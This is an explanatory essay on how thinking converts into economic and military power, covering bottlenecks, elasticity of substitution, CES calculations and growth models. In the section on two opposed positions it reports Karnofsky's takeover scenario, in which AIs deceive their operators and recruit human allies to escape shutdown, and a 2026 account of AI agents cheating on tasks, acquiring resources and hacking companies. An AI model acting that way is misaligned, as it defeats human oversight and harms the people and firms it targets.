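# Returns to cognitive labor in contests for economic and military power

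## What would it mean for thinking to convert into power?

Returns to cognitive labor are the gains in output, military success or control over others that come from more or better thinking. Cognitive labor is work that consists of thinking, such as analysis, planning, design, invention and persuasion, whether people or AI systems do it. Economists study these returns when they ask how research and management raise production, as do military historians when they ask what codebreakers or staff officers contributed to a victory. The returns also matter to the debate about advanced AI, because many arguments that AI systems could overpower humanity assume that abundant cognitive labor soon brings power.

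Suppose two rival countries are equal in size and wealth, and one gains a million analysts who never tire but no new factories, soldiers or power stations. On the first morning, it makes as much steel as it did the day before. But the analysts can read every intercepted radio message, rework the railway timetable, search the rival's software for flaws and design a better tank. Some of this work helps within hours. The tank design helps only after somebody builds the tank, using steel, machine tools and welders that the country was already using for something else. How much stronger is the country after a month, or after ten years?

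### Marginal returns and bottlenecks

The marginal return to an input is the extra result from one more unit of it while the other inputs stay fixed. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of an air force, where hiring more pilots does not help much once the planes run out. If the air force has a hundred planes and sixty pilots, each of the next forty pilots puts another plane in the air, but the forty-first does not. Planes are then the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits the result however abundant the others are. Economists call planes and pilots complementary inputs. Amodei proposed that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon.

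The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes this conversion measurable by treating research as a large set of tasks that either people or machines perform. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how badly a weak task holds up the rest. For a small improvement in the machines, the percentage gain in the speed of progress equals the percentage improvement multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. If machines account for a fifth of spending, making them 10 percent better speeds progress by about 2 percent. That share shrinks as the machines improve, so each further improvement speeds progress less, unless AI also takes over more of the tasks.

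The benefit of more thinkers also depends on the kind of thinking. They help when a job splits into parts that people can do in parallel, such as reading intercepted messages, but may add little when everyone is looking for the same good idea. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) sketched a pessimistic scenario in which results grow with the logarithm of the work, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one. Going from a thousand analysts to a million would then just double the result. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not hold this view himself. He presented it as one end of a range, with runaway self-improvement at the other.

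Faster thinking helps when each step of reasoning depends on the one before. A mind that runs a hundred times faster than a person does a year of human thinking in under four days. But a six-week animal experiment still takes six weeks, long enough for that mind to do about eleven years of human thinking.

Better thinkers may solve problems that no number of ordinary thinkers could. The return to better thinking is the hardest to measure, because until recently there were no minds above the human range to test. Yudkowsky took some of his evidence from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in cognition apparently did not become exponentially harder to get. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

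### Getting more and beating someone

Better planning helps a farmer harvest more grain whatever the neighbors do, but it gains a general nothing if the enemy's planning improves just as much. A contest is a struggle in which one side's effort or skill matters only relative to the other's. Economists describe it with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into chances of winning. If both countries in the example gain a million analysts, both will probably grow richer, but neither will necessarily be closer to winning a war. Conversely, an improvement far too small to show up in national income may decide a battle if it lets one fleet locate the other.

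Thinking can reach the physical world by several routes:

- Better schedules, designs and management get more output from the workers and machines a side already has.
- Research produces weapons, drugs or industrial processes that nobody had before.
- Codebreaking and the study of intelligence reports reveal what the enemy plans to do.
- Analysis of past operations shows commanders how to get more from the same ships, aircraft and troops.
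- Trading, software and other work that needs little equipment earns money, which buys the things that thinking cannot make.
- Persuasion, employment or deception brings in people who have hands and machines of their own.

Money and persuasion are the quickest ways to make up for a lack of factories, but they work only if other people are willing to sell or help. They also only move factories and soldiers that already exist from one side to another.

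### Two opposed positions

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without the powers that earlier writers, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligent machine using, such as hacking computers across the world, manipulating human psychology and inventing overwhelming weapons. He assumed only that the systems could do what a person working remotely can do, and that for whatever reason they coordinated against humanity. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Estimates in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra imply that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel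 of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply.

Karnofsky suggested that the AIs might keep people from switching off their servers by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them, or by deceiving the companies running them. They might do this until they had a base safe from shutdown, where they could develop weapons.

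His arithmetic gives only the size of the population, and he relied on judgment to estimate what resources it could acquire. He conceded it was hard to tell how quickly such a population would develop technology or make money, but thought it quite possible that it would amass a great deal fast. His premise of coordination looks less strange now than it did then. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how groups of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents went on to hack other companies. This is evidence about coordination and hacking, but it doesn't show whether such a group could acquire industrial or military strength.

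The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Each has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. They also object to the word "intelligence". In a passage that Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, they split intelligence into capability and power, and use this distinction to argue against the idea that human labor will become superfluous. They think people and organizations will stay in control, and that a growing part of human work will consist of controlling AI.

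More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called advanced AI transformative and predicted that its capabilities would keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organizations change. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as the starting point for analysis, and the next question is how to make the trials faster.

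Part of this disagreement is about who is doing the thinking. A hospital that wants to use AI needs regulators, staff and patients to agree. A hostile group that steals computing time and hires people under false names doesn't need anyone's approval, but both need chips, electricity and time.

### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei stands between the two camps. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and can do anything a person can do through a computer. This combines number, speed and quality, so a forecast about the whole country does not show which of them is responsible for the predicted effects. He finds it implausible that such a country would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that it would add very little.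 He guesses that five factors would hold it back.

The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. The third is intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, which are laws, habits, the behavior of governments and the duty not to harm people. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight. The last is physical laws, which limit how many transistors fit reliably on a chip and set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

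Amodei expects these bottlenecks to restrain intelligence heavily at first, then less as intelligence is used to find more ways around them, with physical laws as the exception. A clever enough researcher might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Amodei also assumes an AI that does not want to break laws or hurt anyone. A hostile AI, or a state at war, would face fewer of the human constraints.

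One way to judge whether thinking is the scarce input in a field is to look at the field's history, as Amodei does for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries came late. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Amodei concludes that having many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more. The CRISPR case only partly supports him, because laboratory tools and background knowledge also improved during those 25 years, and it is hard to know how many of those years a cleverer biologist would have saved.

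Critics have attacked the essay from both sides. A commenter in a GreaterWrong discussion did not see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or bypassed. Kapoor and colleagues cite the prediction that a century of progress will fit into a few years as an example of technological determinism, which they say often ignores bottlenecks. The essay does list five bottlenecks, but the criticism is reasonable if the dispute is over how quickly they can be overcome. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) objects more specifically that superior intelligence brings a large advantage only where there are many possible hypotheses and the evidence is noisy. It adds that in the physical sciences, these are the cases in which researchers need specially designed experiments, each of which takes some minimum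 time.

### Is there a ceiling on intelligence?

The argument so far assumes that thinking can get much better than it is. François Chollet, an AI researcher who specializes in measuring AI capabilities, doubts this. In posts from March 2026, which Noah Smith (2026) discusses on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimum. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where improvements become marginal once the ball is very round. He thinks individual people are not quite at the optimum. He expects machines to have greater speed and perfect recall as well, but thinks people can get most of that from external tools.

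Smith, an economics writer, thinks this may be true of some kinds of thinking. Smith's example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman on mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person on where to get lunch, possibly because nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch. Smith also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that chance plays so large a part in events such as elections that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone can, and that AI will not meaningfully outperform them. Smith adds that the world still looks ordinary even though an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Employment and productivity figures show nothing dramatic. A ceiling on intelligence would explain that, but so would bottlenecks or slow adoption.

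In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, Rob Bensinger and colleagues (2025) reply that nothing stops AI at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. This shows that people can be very far from the optimum even at something they have studied for centuries. But Go has fixed rules, no hidden information and unlimited practice, so it is weaker evidence about war or politics, where luck and concealment matter more.

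Alex Towell disputes the image of the ball in the blog post *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once. A notebook stores more, but it does not let its owner see a pattern that exists only across five hundred variables taken together. Towell says protein folding was a problem of this sort, and that scientists with supercomputers worked on it for decades before the AI system AlphaFold solved it. Human minds may therefore be close to optimal for the problems our ancestors faced and far from optimal for others. However, AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so it also illustrates Amodei's point about the need for data.

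*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also considers a plateau near the human level unlikely, especially for groups of AIs that can share what they learn at high bandwidth, though even these groups would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. Progress could also stall between the human level and the theoretical maximum. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists possible causes, including the limits of silicon chips, gaps in the training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process.

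Smith suspects that the height of the ceiling matters less than people think. Even if no machine ever outthinks the best humans by much, a country can build more machine thinkers the way it builds any other capital, which it cannot do with people. AI could also learn factory know-how that no single person has. The German company Zeiss, for example, makes its extraordinarily smooth mirrors using countless small tricks spread across many employees. And there may be regularities in nature or society, which Smith calls "cloud laws", that are too diffuse for any person to grasp but that a machine could exploit. Smith says that if they are common, Chollet is wrong. But more machine thinkers require data centers and electricity, and Smith's way of capturing factory know-how requires sensors throughout the plant and many small trials on the production line.

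## How far can thinking replace machines, materials and energy?

A good engineer can design a bridge that needs less steel, but every bridge needs some. The elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more thinking for each unit of physical work, then σ is 0.5. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1, like the planes and pilots in Amodei's air force, and substitutes when it is above 1, like butter and margarine.

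The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function uses this number to work out how much an economy produces. It treats output as a kind of average of the inputs, and the lower σ is, the closer that average lies to the scarcest input. For physical work P and thinking T, output Y is

Y = [a·P^r + (1 − a)·T^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much physical work matters. At σ = 1 the exponent r is zero, and the formula gives way to a simple product, P^a × T^(1−a).

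Take an economy that gives both inputs equal weight and starts with one unit of each, which produces one unit of output. If it then adds thinking but no physical work, its output grows like this:

| Units of thinking | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

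When σ is below 1, r is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. So the thinking term drops out of the sum as thinking grows, and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/r) × P, which is 2 in this example. When σ is 1 or more, output has no ceiling. But when σ is above 1, the formula also lets an economy produce goods with no physical work, which can't be right for one that makes food and houses. A σ above 1 can therefore hold only over a limited range.

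### What free thinking would be worth

Nobody can observe the weight a, but statisticians can observe spending. Let s be the share of spending that goes to thinking. In competitive markets, the share that goes to physical work, 1 − s, equals a·P^r/Y^r. Once thinking is free and unlimited, output is a^(1/r) × P. Dividing this by the old output gives (1 − s)^(1/r), so output rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

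*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) derives the same limit. If thinking takes half of all spending and σ is 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2.

This leaves the former thinkers idle, along with their offices and equipment. Suppose instead that they all move to the remaining tasks and are as useful there as the people and equipment already doing them. Those tasks then have 1/(1 − s) times the resources they had before, and output rises by that factor again. The total is

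(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

which is 4 in the same example. Both results depend heavily on σ, as these figures for s = 0.5 show:

| σ | Other inputs stay where they are | Freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 1,024 |

If σ is below 1, there is always a ceiling, though it may be so high that it hardly matters. If σ is zero, free cognitive labor adds nothing unless the people it replaces take up other work. How many can do so depends on the time available. Accountants can't retrain as welders in a month, so the first formula is more accurate for a short war, while the second is more accurate for a decade of peace.

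### Slow tasks and weak links

A low σ also changes what people spend their money on. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that activities whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slowly improving ones grow, a pattern now called the Baumol effect. A barber cuts hair about as fast as a barber did a century ago, but must earn enough not to leave for a better-paid job. Haircuts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods. People still want haircuts, so they spend more of their income on them.

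In the example with σ = 0.5, if the price of thinking falls a hundredfold, its share of spending drops from 50 percent to 9 percent. Another hundredfold fall takes the share to about 1 percent. Each further improvement then adds less, as with the machines in Benjamin Jones's research budget.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds the Baumol effect into a model of automation and concludes that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they have left are indispensable and expensive.

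Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model shows a related limit on the gains from improving quality. Kremer assumed that a product works only if every step in making it goes right, so the chances of success multiply. If ten steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, the whole succeeds only 35 percent of the time. Perfecting nine of them raises this to 90 percent, and it can go no higher unless the tenth improves, because a step can't do better than succeed every time.

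The O-ring model is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986 when one of the seals failed in cold weather. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the shuttle and the ASML machines that make computer chips as examples of weak links. But the shuttle's weak link was partly human judgment, because engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold and their managers overruled them. A better decision would have saved the shuttle even with the same seals.

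Weak links also help anyone who wants to do damage. Charles Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to cause harm. For example, an attacker wouldn't have to outproduce a country to disable its power grid.

### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of σ are for capital and labor. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated σ for American manufacturing, and Jones and Tonetti report their values as 0.5 to 0.7. In *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (2025), Alwyn Young used accounts for 61 private US industries from 1987 to 2021 and estimated σ at around a half, which Jones and Tonetti report as 0.4 to 0.5.

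These numbers are hard to estimate. A firm may buy more machines per worker because machines have become cheaper relative to wages, or because new technology has changed how useful machines and workers are. Economists showed in the 1970s that data on prices and quantities can't separate the two explanations without a further assumption. Young assumes that shocks to the productivity of different inputs are unrelated, and calls the assumption "heroic".

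Other methods mostly give similar answers. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Sebastian Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, and three quarters of them were below 1. Young reports that the average estimate is about 0.5 after correction for publication bias, while Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from the same study. In the example above, a value of 0.5 allows a fourfold gain when the freed inputs move, while 0.3 allows only a 2.7-fold gain.

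Jones and Tonetti also argue that the σ between capital and labor is an upper bound on the σ between tasks. Firms can move a task from a worker to a machine, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

But the split between capital and labor is a poor match for the split between physical work and thinking, because a bricklayer counts as labor and a server counts as capital. Vahagn Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital and traditional capital*, comes somewhat closer by separating computers, software and other intellectual property from traditional capital. Jerbashian used data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020 and found that information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor, whereas traditional capital complements it. This supports the idea that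 information machines can replace workers, but it doesn't show that they can replace physical equipment such as cranes.

The evidence on materials is thinner. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites work by Enghin Atalay that puts σ close to zero among the materials and parts that American industries buy from one another. For example, a carmaker that runs out of tires can't use extra windshields instead. Young's best-fitting model also has a low σ between purchased inputs on one side and capital and labor on the other, but σ is high in the second-best model.

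Computers offer a different kind of test, because their price has fallen so far. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but, as Charles Jones remarks, we are not 100 million times more productive. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American private-business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. They consider this what we should expect if σ is below 1.

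The computer figures are the best available evidence of what happens when a kind of machine thinking becomes almost free. But the computers of those decades calculated, stored and copied, while people still had to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Human judgment may have been as much of a bottleneck as steel or electricity. If so, the same figures give reason to think AI that supplies judgment could be worth a great deal.

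### Intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu have built a model that separates thinking from physical work. In the blog post *Intelligence saturation*, Kording introduces it with a baseball player whose brain becomes infinitely clever. The player would still miss some balls, because an arm can move only so fast.

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work a person or machine can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector because they need somebody in the room. Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital, and workers go to the sector where they are worth most. A CES function then combines the two sectors' output.

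Kording and Marinescu expect the intelligence sector to grow much faster than the physical sector. They estimate that the price of AI for a given task falls by about half every six months, or a thousandfold in five years. America's capital input grew 3.4 percent a year between 1987 and 2024, and the price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 over thirty years. The physical sector therefore soon becomes the bottleneck. With σ below 1, output then approaches a ceiling however fast AI grows, which they call intelligence saturation.

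They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors, at 0.6. They found no direct measurement of it, so they used the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labor in manufacturing, reasoning that capital is more like a physical input and labor more like intelligence. With a σ of 1.33, saturation disappears. The model therefore shows what follows if thinking and physical work are complements, but it doesn't establish whether they are. Kording acknowledges this on the blog, where he calls σ the key parameter that nobody is measuring.

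The ceiling in their model need not be low, either. They give the physical sector an illustrative weight of 0.2, so roughly 80 percent of spending goes to intelligence. With these values and a σ of 0.6, the first formula gives an elevenfold rise in output before anybody changes jobs.

Kording and Marinescu also cite evidence about people. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise, and a study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. This suggests that a high test score isn't enough for success. But the evidence covers only differences within the human range, and salaries depend on luck, ambition and choice of career as well as on what thinking can accomplish.

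### Could AI change σ?

Apart from the computer figures, the evidence comes from periods when relative prices changed slowly and firms mostly kept to familiar methods. Advanced AI might redesign those methods. Video calls already replace some flights, and simulations replace some physical crash tests. Kording and Marinescu accept that substitution becomes easier over time if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones.

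If σ stays at 0.5 but redesign raises the share of spending on work that AI can do for free from 50 to 90 percent, the formulas give a much larger possible gain. It rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 if the other inputs stay where they are, and from 4 to 100 if the freed inputs move to the remaining work. Making the AI smarter at the original tasks would not increase the gain, because the formulas already treat those tasks as free. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether smart AI is good at finding such redesigns.

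AI could also direct people who lack skill. A novice with a camera and an earpiece might do part of an electrician's job if an AI watched and told them which wire to connect. That would make skilled physical work less scarce without robots, and would help displaced office workers move to the remaining tasks, as the second formula assumes. The novice would still need tools and copper wire, and some manual skills take practice.

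Robots might improve quickly too. A reader of Kording's blog objected that robots may be held back mainly by their intelligence, in which case better AI would relieve the physical bottleneck as well. Kording and Marinescu answer the general point by saying that the sectors can be relabeled, so that whatever machines can't do cheaply becomes the "human domain" and the rest becomes the "machine domain". The model keeps its structure, but the human domain could become very small, which would make the ceiling far higher.

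The closest attempt to measure the relevant σ is Matthew Barnett's *Consequences of automating remote work* (2025), published by Epoch AI, which estimates σ between remote and in-person work. About a third of the American workforce suddenly went online during the Covid-19 pandemic, and output held up well enough for Barnett to conclude that this σ is probably high. According to the Forum critique, Barnett's estimate is about 12 and the optimistic scenario uses 10.

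*Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that the jobs that went online were the ones best suited to remote work, so their success is weak evidence about cleaners or firefighters. Government stimulus also propped up output at the time. Even a correct estimate of 10 might not hold after a large change. The paper illustrates this with an imagined economy that has an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, both of which need some remote and some in-person work. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can easily replace one kind of work with the other.

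At first, cheaper remote work draws customers to the accountants, and the economy as a whole looks flexible, with a σ of about 10. Once most customers have switched, σ falls below 1 because the accountants still need some in-person work. In one version of the model, output never gets much past 2.3 times its starting level, even with a thousand times as much remote work, while in another it rises fiftyfold. Estimates of σ based on small changes can therefore be too high as well as too low.

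How long a physical bottleneck lasts also matters. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Marc Bara (2025) assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing to automate as an hour of cognitive work. If the world's computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, machines in his example take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The ten-million figure is a rough guess, and 22 percent is slow growth. If computing power doubled every year, full automation would take about 27 years, and more efficient software would shorten that further. Even then, people or other machines would have to build the machines and supply the ore and electricity they need.

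## How much more would an economy produce if thinking were free?

Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on software. If software became free and unlimited, firms and households would use far more of it, but they would still need buildings, nurses and fuel. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated in a February 2026 talk, summarized by Princeton (2026), that infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 percent, roughly what the American economy normally grows in a year.

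Thinking as a whole takes a much larger share of spending than software does. Jones estimated the gain from free thinking in two versions of his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, with very different results. Clark (2026) quotes the January 2026 version at length in *Import AI 442*. In that version, knowledge workers earn about a third of GDP, and GDP would rise by 50 percent if machines could do unlimited amounts of their work. Spread over a decade, that would add about 5 percentage points to growth each year, or a little over 4 with compounding, and then the boost would end. Jones called it "perhaps surprising" that infinite cognitive output might be worth so little.

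In the journal version, cognitive labor makes up half of the economy's inputs, and replacing all of it raises GDP by 19 percent, according to the journal's managing editor in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

Thinking's share rose between the two versions, yet the gain fell by more than half, probably because of a lower elasticity of substitution, σ. With other inputs fixed, the limit formula gives a gain of exactly 50 percent for a share of one third and a σ of 0.5, but 19 percent for a share of one half and a σ of 0.2. Jones and Tonetti's joint paper also uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The 2 percent gain for software fits a σ of 0.5. With a σ of 0.2, free software would add only half a percent.

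The table shows output after thinking becomes free, as a multiple of the original output. As before, the people and equipment that used to do the thinking either stay idle or move to the remaining tasks.

| σ | Thinking is 1/3 of spending, others stay | Thinking is 1/2, others stay | Thinking is 1/3, others move | Thinking is 1/2, others move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.66 | 2.4 |
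| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 38 | 512 | 58 | 1,024 |

Whether thinking takes a third or a half of spending matters much less than σ does. But even if σ is 0.2, the 19 percent gain holds only if half the economy's inputs go idle. If those inputs all moved to other work, as most would have time to do over twenty years, output would more than double.

These calculations also keep technology fixed. They include the work of free accountants, designers and chemists, but not the new drugs or cheaper solar panels that the chemists might invent. If free cognitive labor kept producing inventions, the economy could keep growing after the one-off gain. Economists need a model of growth over time to estimate that further growth.

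### What machines have contributed so far

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) pointed out that electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that time without moving the economy far from this trend. One explanation is that ideas get harder to find, so the economy needed each of these inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent. If so, AI may be the next invention that keeps growth from slowing. Jones regards this as the pessimistic case. He thinks AI will change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five.

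*Past Automation and Future A.I.* uses the same history to estimate how much growth came from automation. Jones and Tonetti divide production into many tasks. A firm gives each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. The tasks are complements, so the firm needs all of them.

Suppose a firm's payroll clerks cost as much as a computer that could replace them. The firm saves nothing on the day it switches, but it gains later because computers improve faster than clerks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's in every sector they studied. With a gap of 3 points, the computer's productivity relative to the clerks' doubles in about 23 years.

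People, by contrast, have hardly improved by this measure. Their average progress and every other source of productivity growth together add up to −0.1 percent a year in American private business since 1950. An accountant today gets through much more work than one did then, but most of the difference counts as the computer's contribution, since the computer has taken over the arithmetic while talking to a client still takes about as long as it did.

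Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving and the amounts of capital and labor kept growing at their actual rates. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Factories would have stamped metal parts ever more cheaply, but typists and telephone operators would have worked at the old speed and taken a growing share of costs.

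The 87 percent figure depends on some bold steps. Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines took over in which years. No statistical office records this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call the resulting measurement "heroic". They also assume that the tasks firms automate at any given time have higher than average labor costs, and that firms never give a task back to people. Finally, they treat the list of tasks as fixed, so the model can't include an activity that is really new. In agriculture, for example, tilling the soil is always the same task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox and plow or with a satellite-guided tractor.

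Still, the finding that growth comes mostly from giving machines more kinds of work doesn't depend on the exact percentage. It suggests that a fairly ordinary AI that could manage a warehouse, treat patients and repair pipes might add a great deal to output, while one that surpassed every mathematician but could do nothing else would add little.

### Growth that feeds on itself

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks. Some of those tasks are part of research, and automating them produces more ideas. This loop alone is enough to make growth accelerate, though how far experiments and waiting time slow it is a separate question.

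The model has two scenarios. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business as a whole, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, and growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060.

Income becomes infinite in the equations, but no real economy could reach that point. If an economy takes 16 years to double, then 8 years to double again, then 4, then 2, and so on, it doubles an unlimited number of times within 32 years. A real economy would first run out of land, energy or something else that the model leaves out. So the date only marks roughly when growth would become so fast that the equations no longer describe a real economy.

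The explosion happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links. A calculation with the limit formulas shows why the last few tasks matter so much. With a σ of 0.2, and with everyone free to move to the remaining work, output rises as follows:

| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Output if the freed inputs move |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 times as high |
| 90 percent | 18 times as high |
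| 99 percent | 316 times as high |

An economy that had automated half its work could be growing slowly and still be close to enormous growth, if the other half were automated soon after. Slow growth in the early years of automation is therefore weak evidence about what comes later. But nobody knows whether the last tasks will be automated quickly or whether some will take decades.

The simulations have changed considerably from draft to draft, and the March version includes a warning that the numbers may change again. In a February abstract, Jones and Tonetti reported that the acceleration would make output 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise be. (This 19 percent is unrelated to the one-off gain from free cognitive labor.) According to Princeton's summary of the February talk, machines' productivity had grown 5 percent a year faster than people's,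 and full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. Most of the difference between two centuries and 2060 seems to come from adding a scenario based on the computer industry, and much less from new discoveries about how economies work.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) treats the paper as a good example of why the two camps fail to persuade each other. Economists see weak links as serious constraints on growth, while many people at AI companies expect large effects within decades or even years. Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but disputes the timing. In the fastest scenario, which the post calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, with automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

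That is a disagreement about how fast machines learn new tasks, and historical data can't settle it. The computer industry is the fastest precedent Jones and Tonetti could find, but its engineers were human, and automation could go faster if AI systems do most of the engineering. But that industry works mostly with standardized products in clean, controlled factories, and a nursing home or a building site is a harder place for a machine to work.

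### Scenarios for the next few years

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers a much shorter period, following the US economy from 2026 to 2030. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work. This raises productivity but also puts people out of work, and they must search for jobs in other occupations. The model therefore directly addresses whether freed workers move, while the one-off calculations rely on an assumption about it.

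Annual growth is 2.4 percent in a scenario of modest change, 5.4 percent in one of substantial change and 15.4 percent in one of extreme change. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. An economy doubles in 29 years at 2.4 percent growth and in less than five at 15.4 percent.

The highest figure does not necessarily mean explosive growth. If making thinking free eventually doubles output, and the whole gain arrives within five years, output grows by almost 15 percent a year during that time. Growth could then fall back to 2 percent. To tell a one-off jump from an explosion, economists would have to see whether growth stayed high after AI had taken over the cognitive tasks, which a forecast that stops in 2030 can't show.

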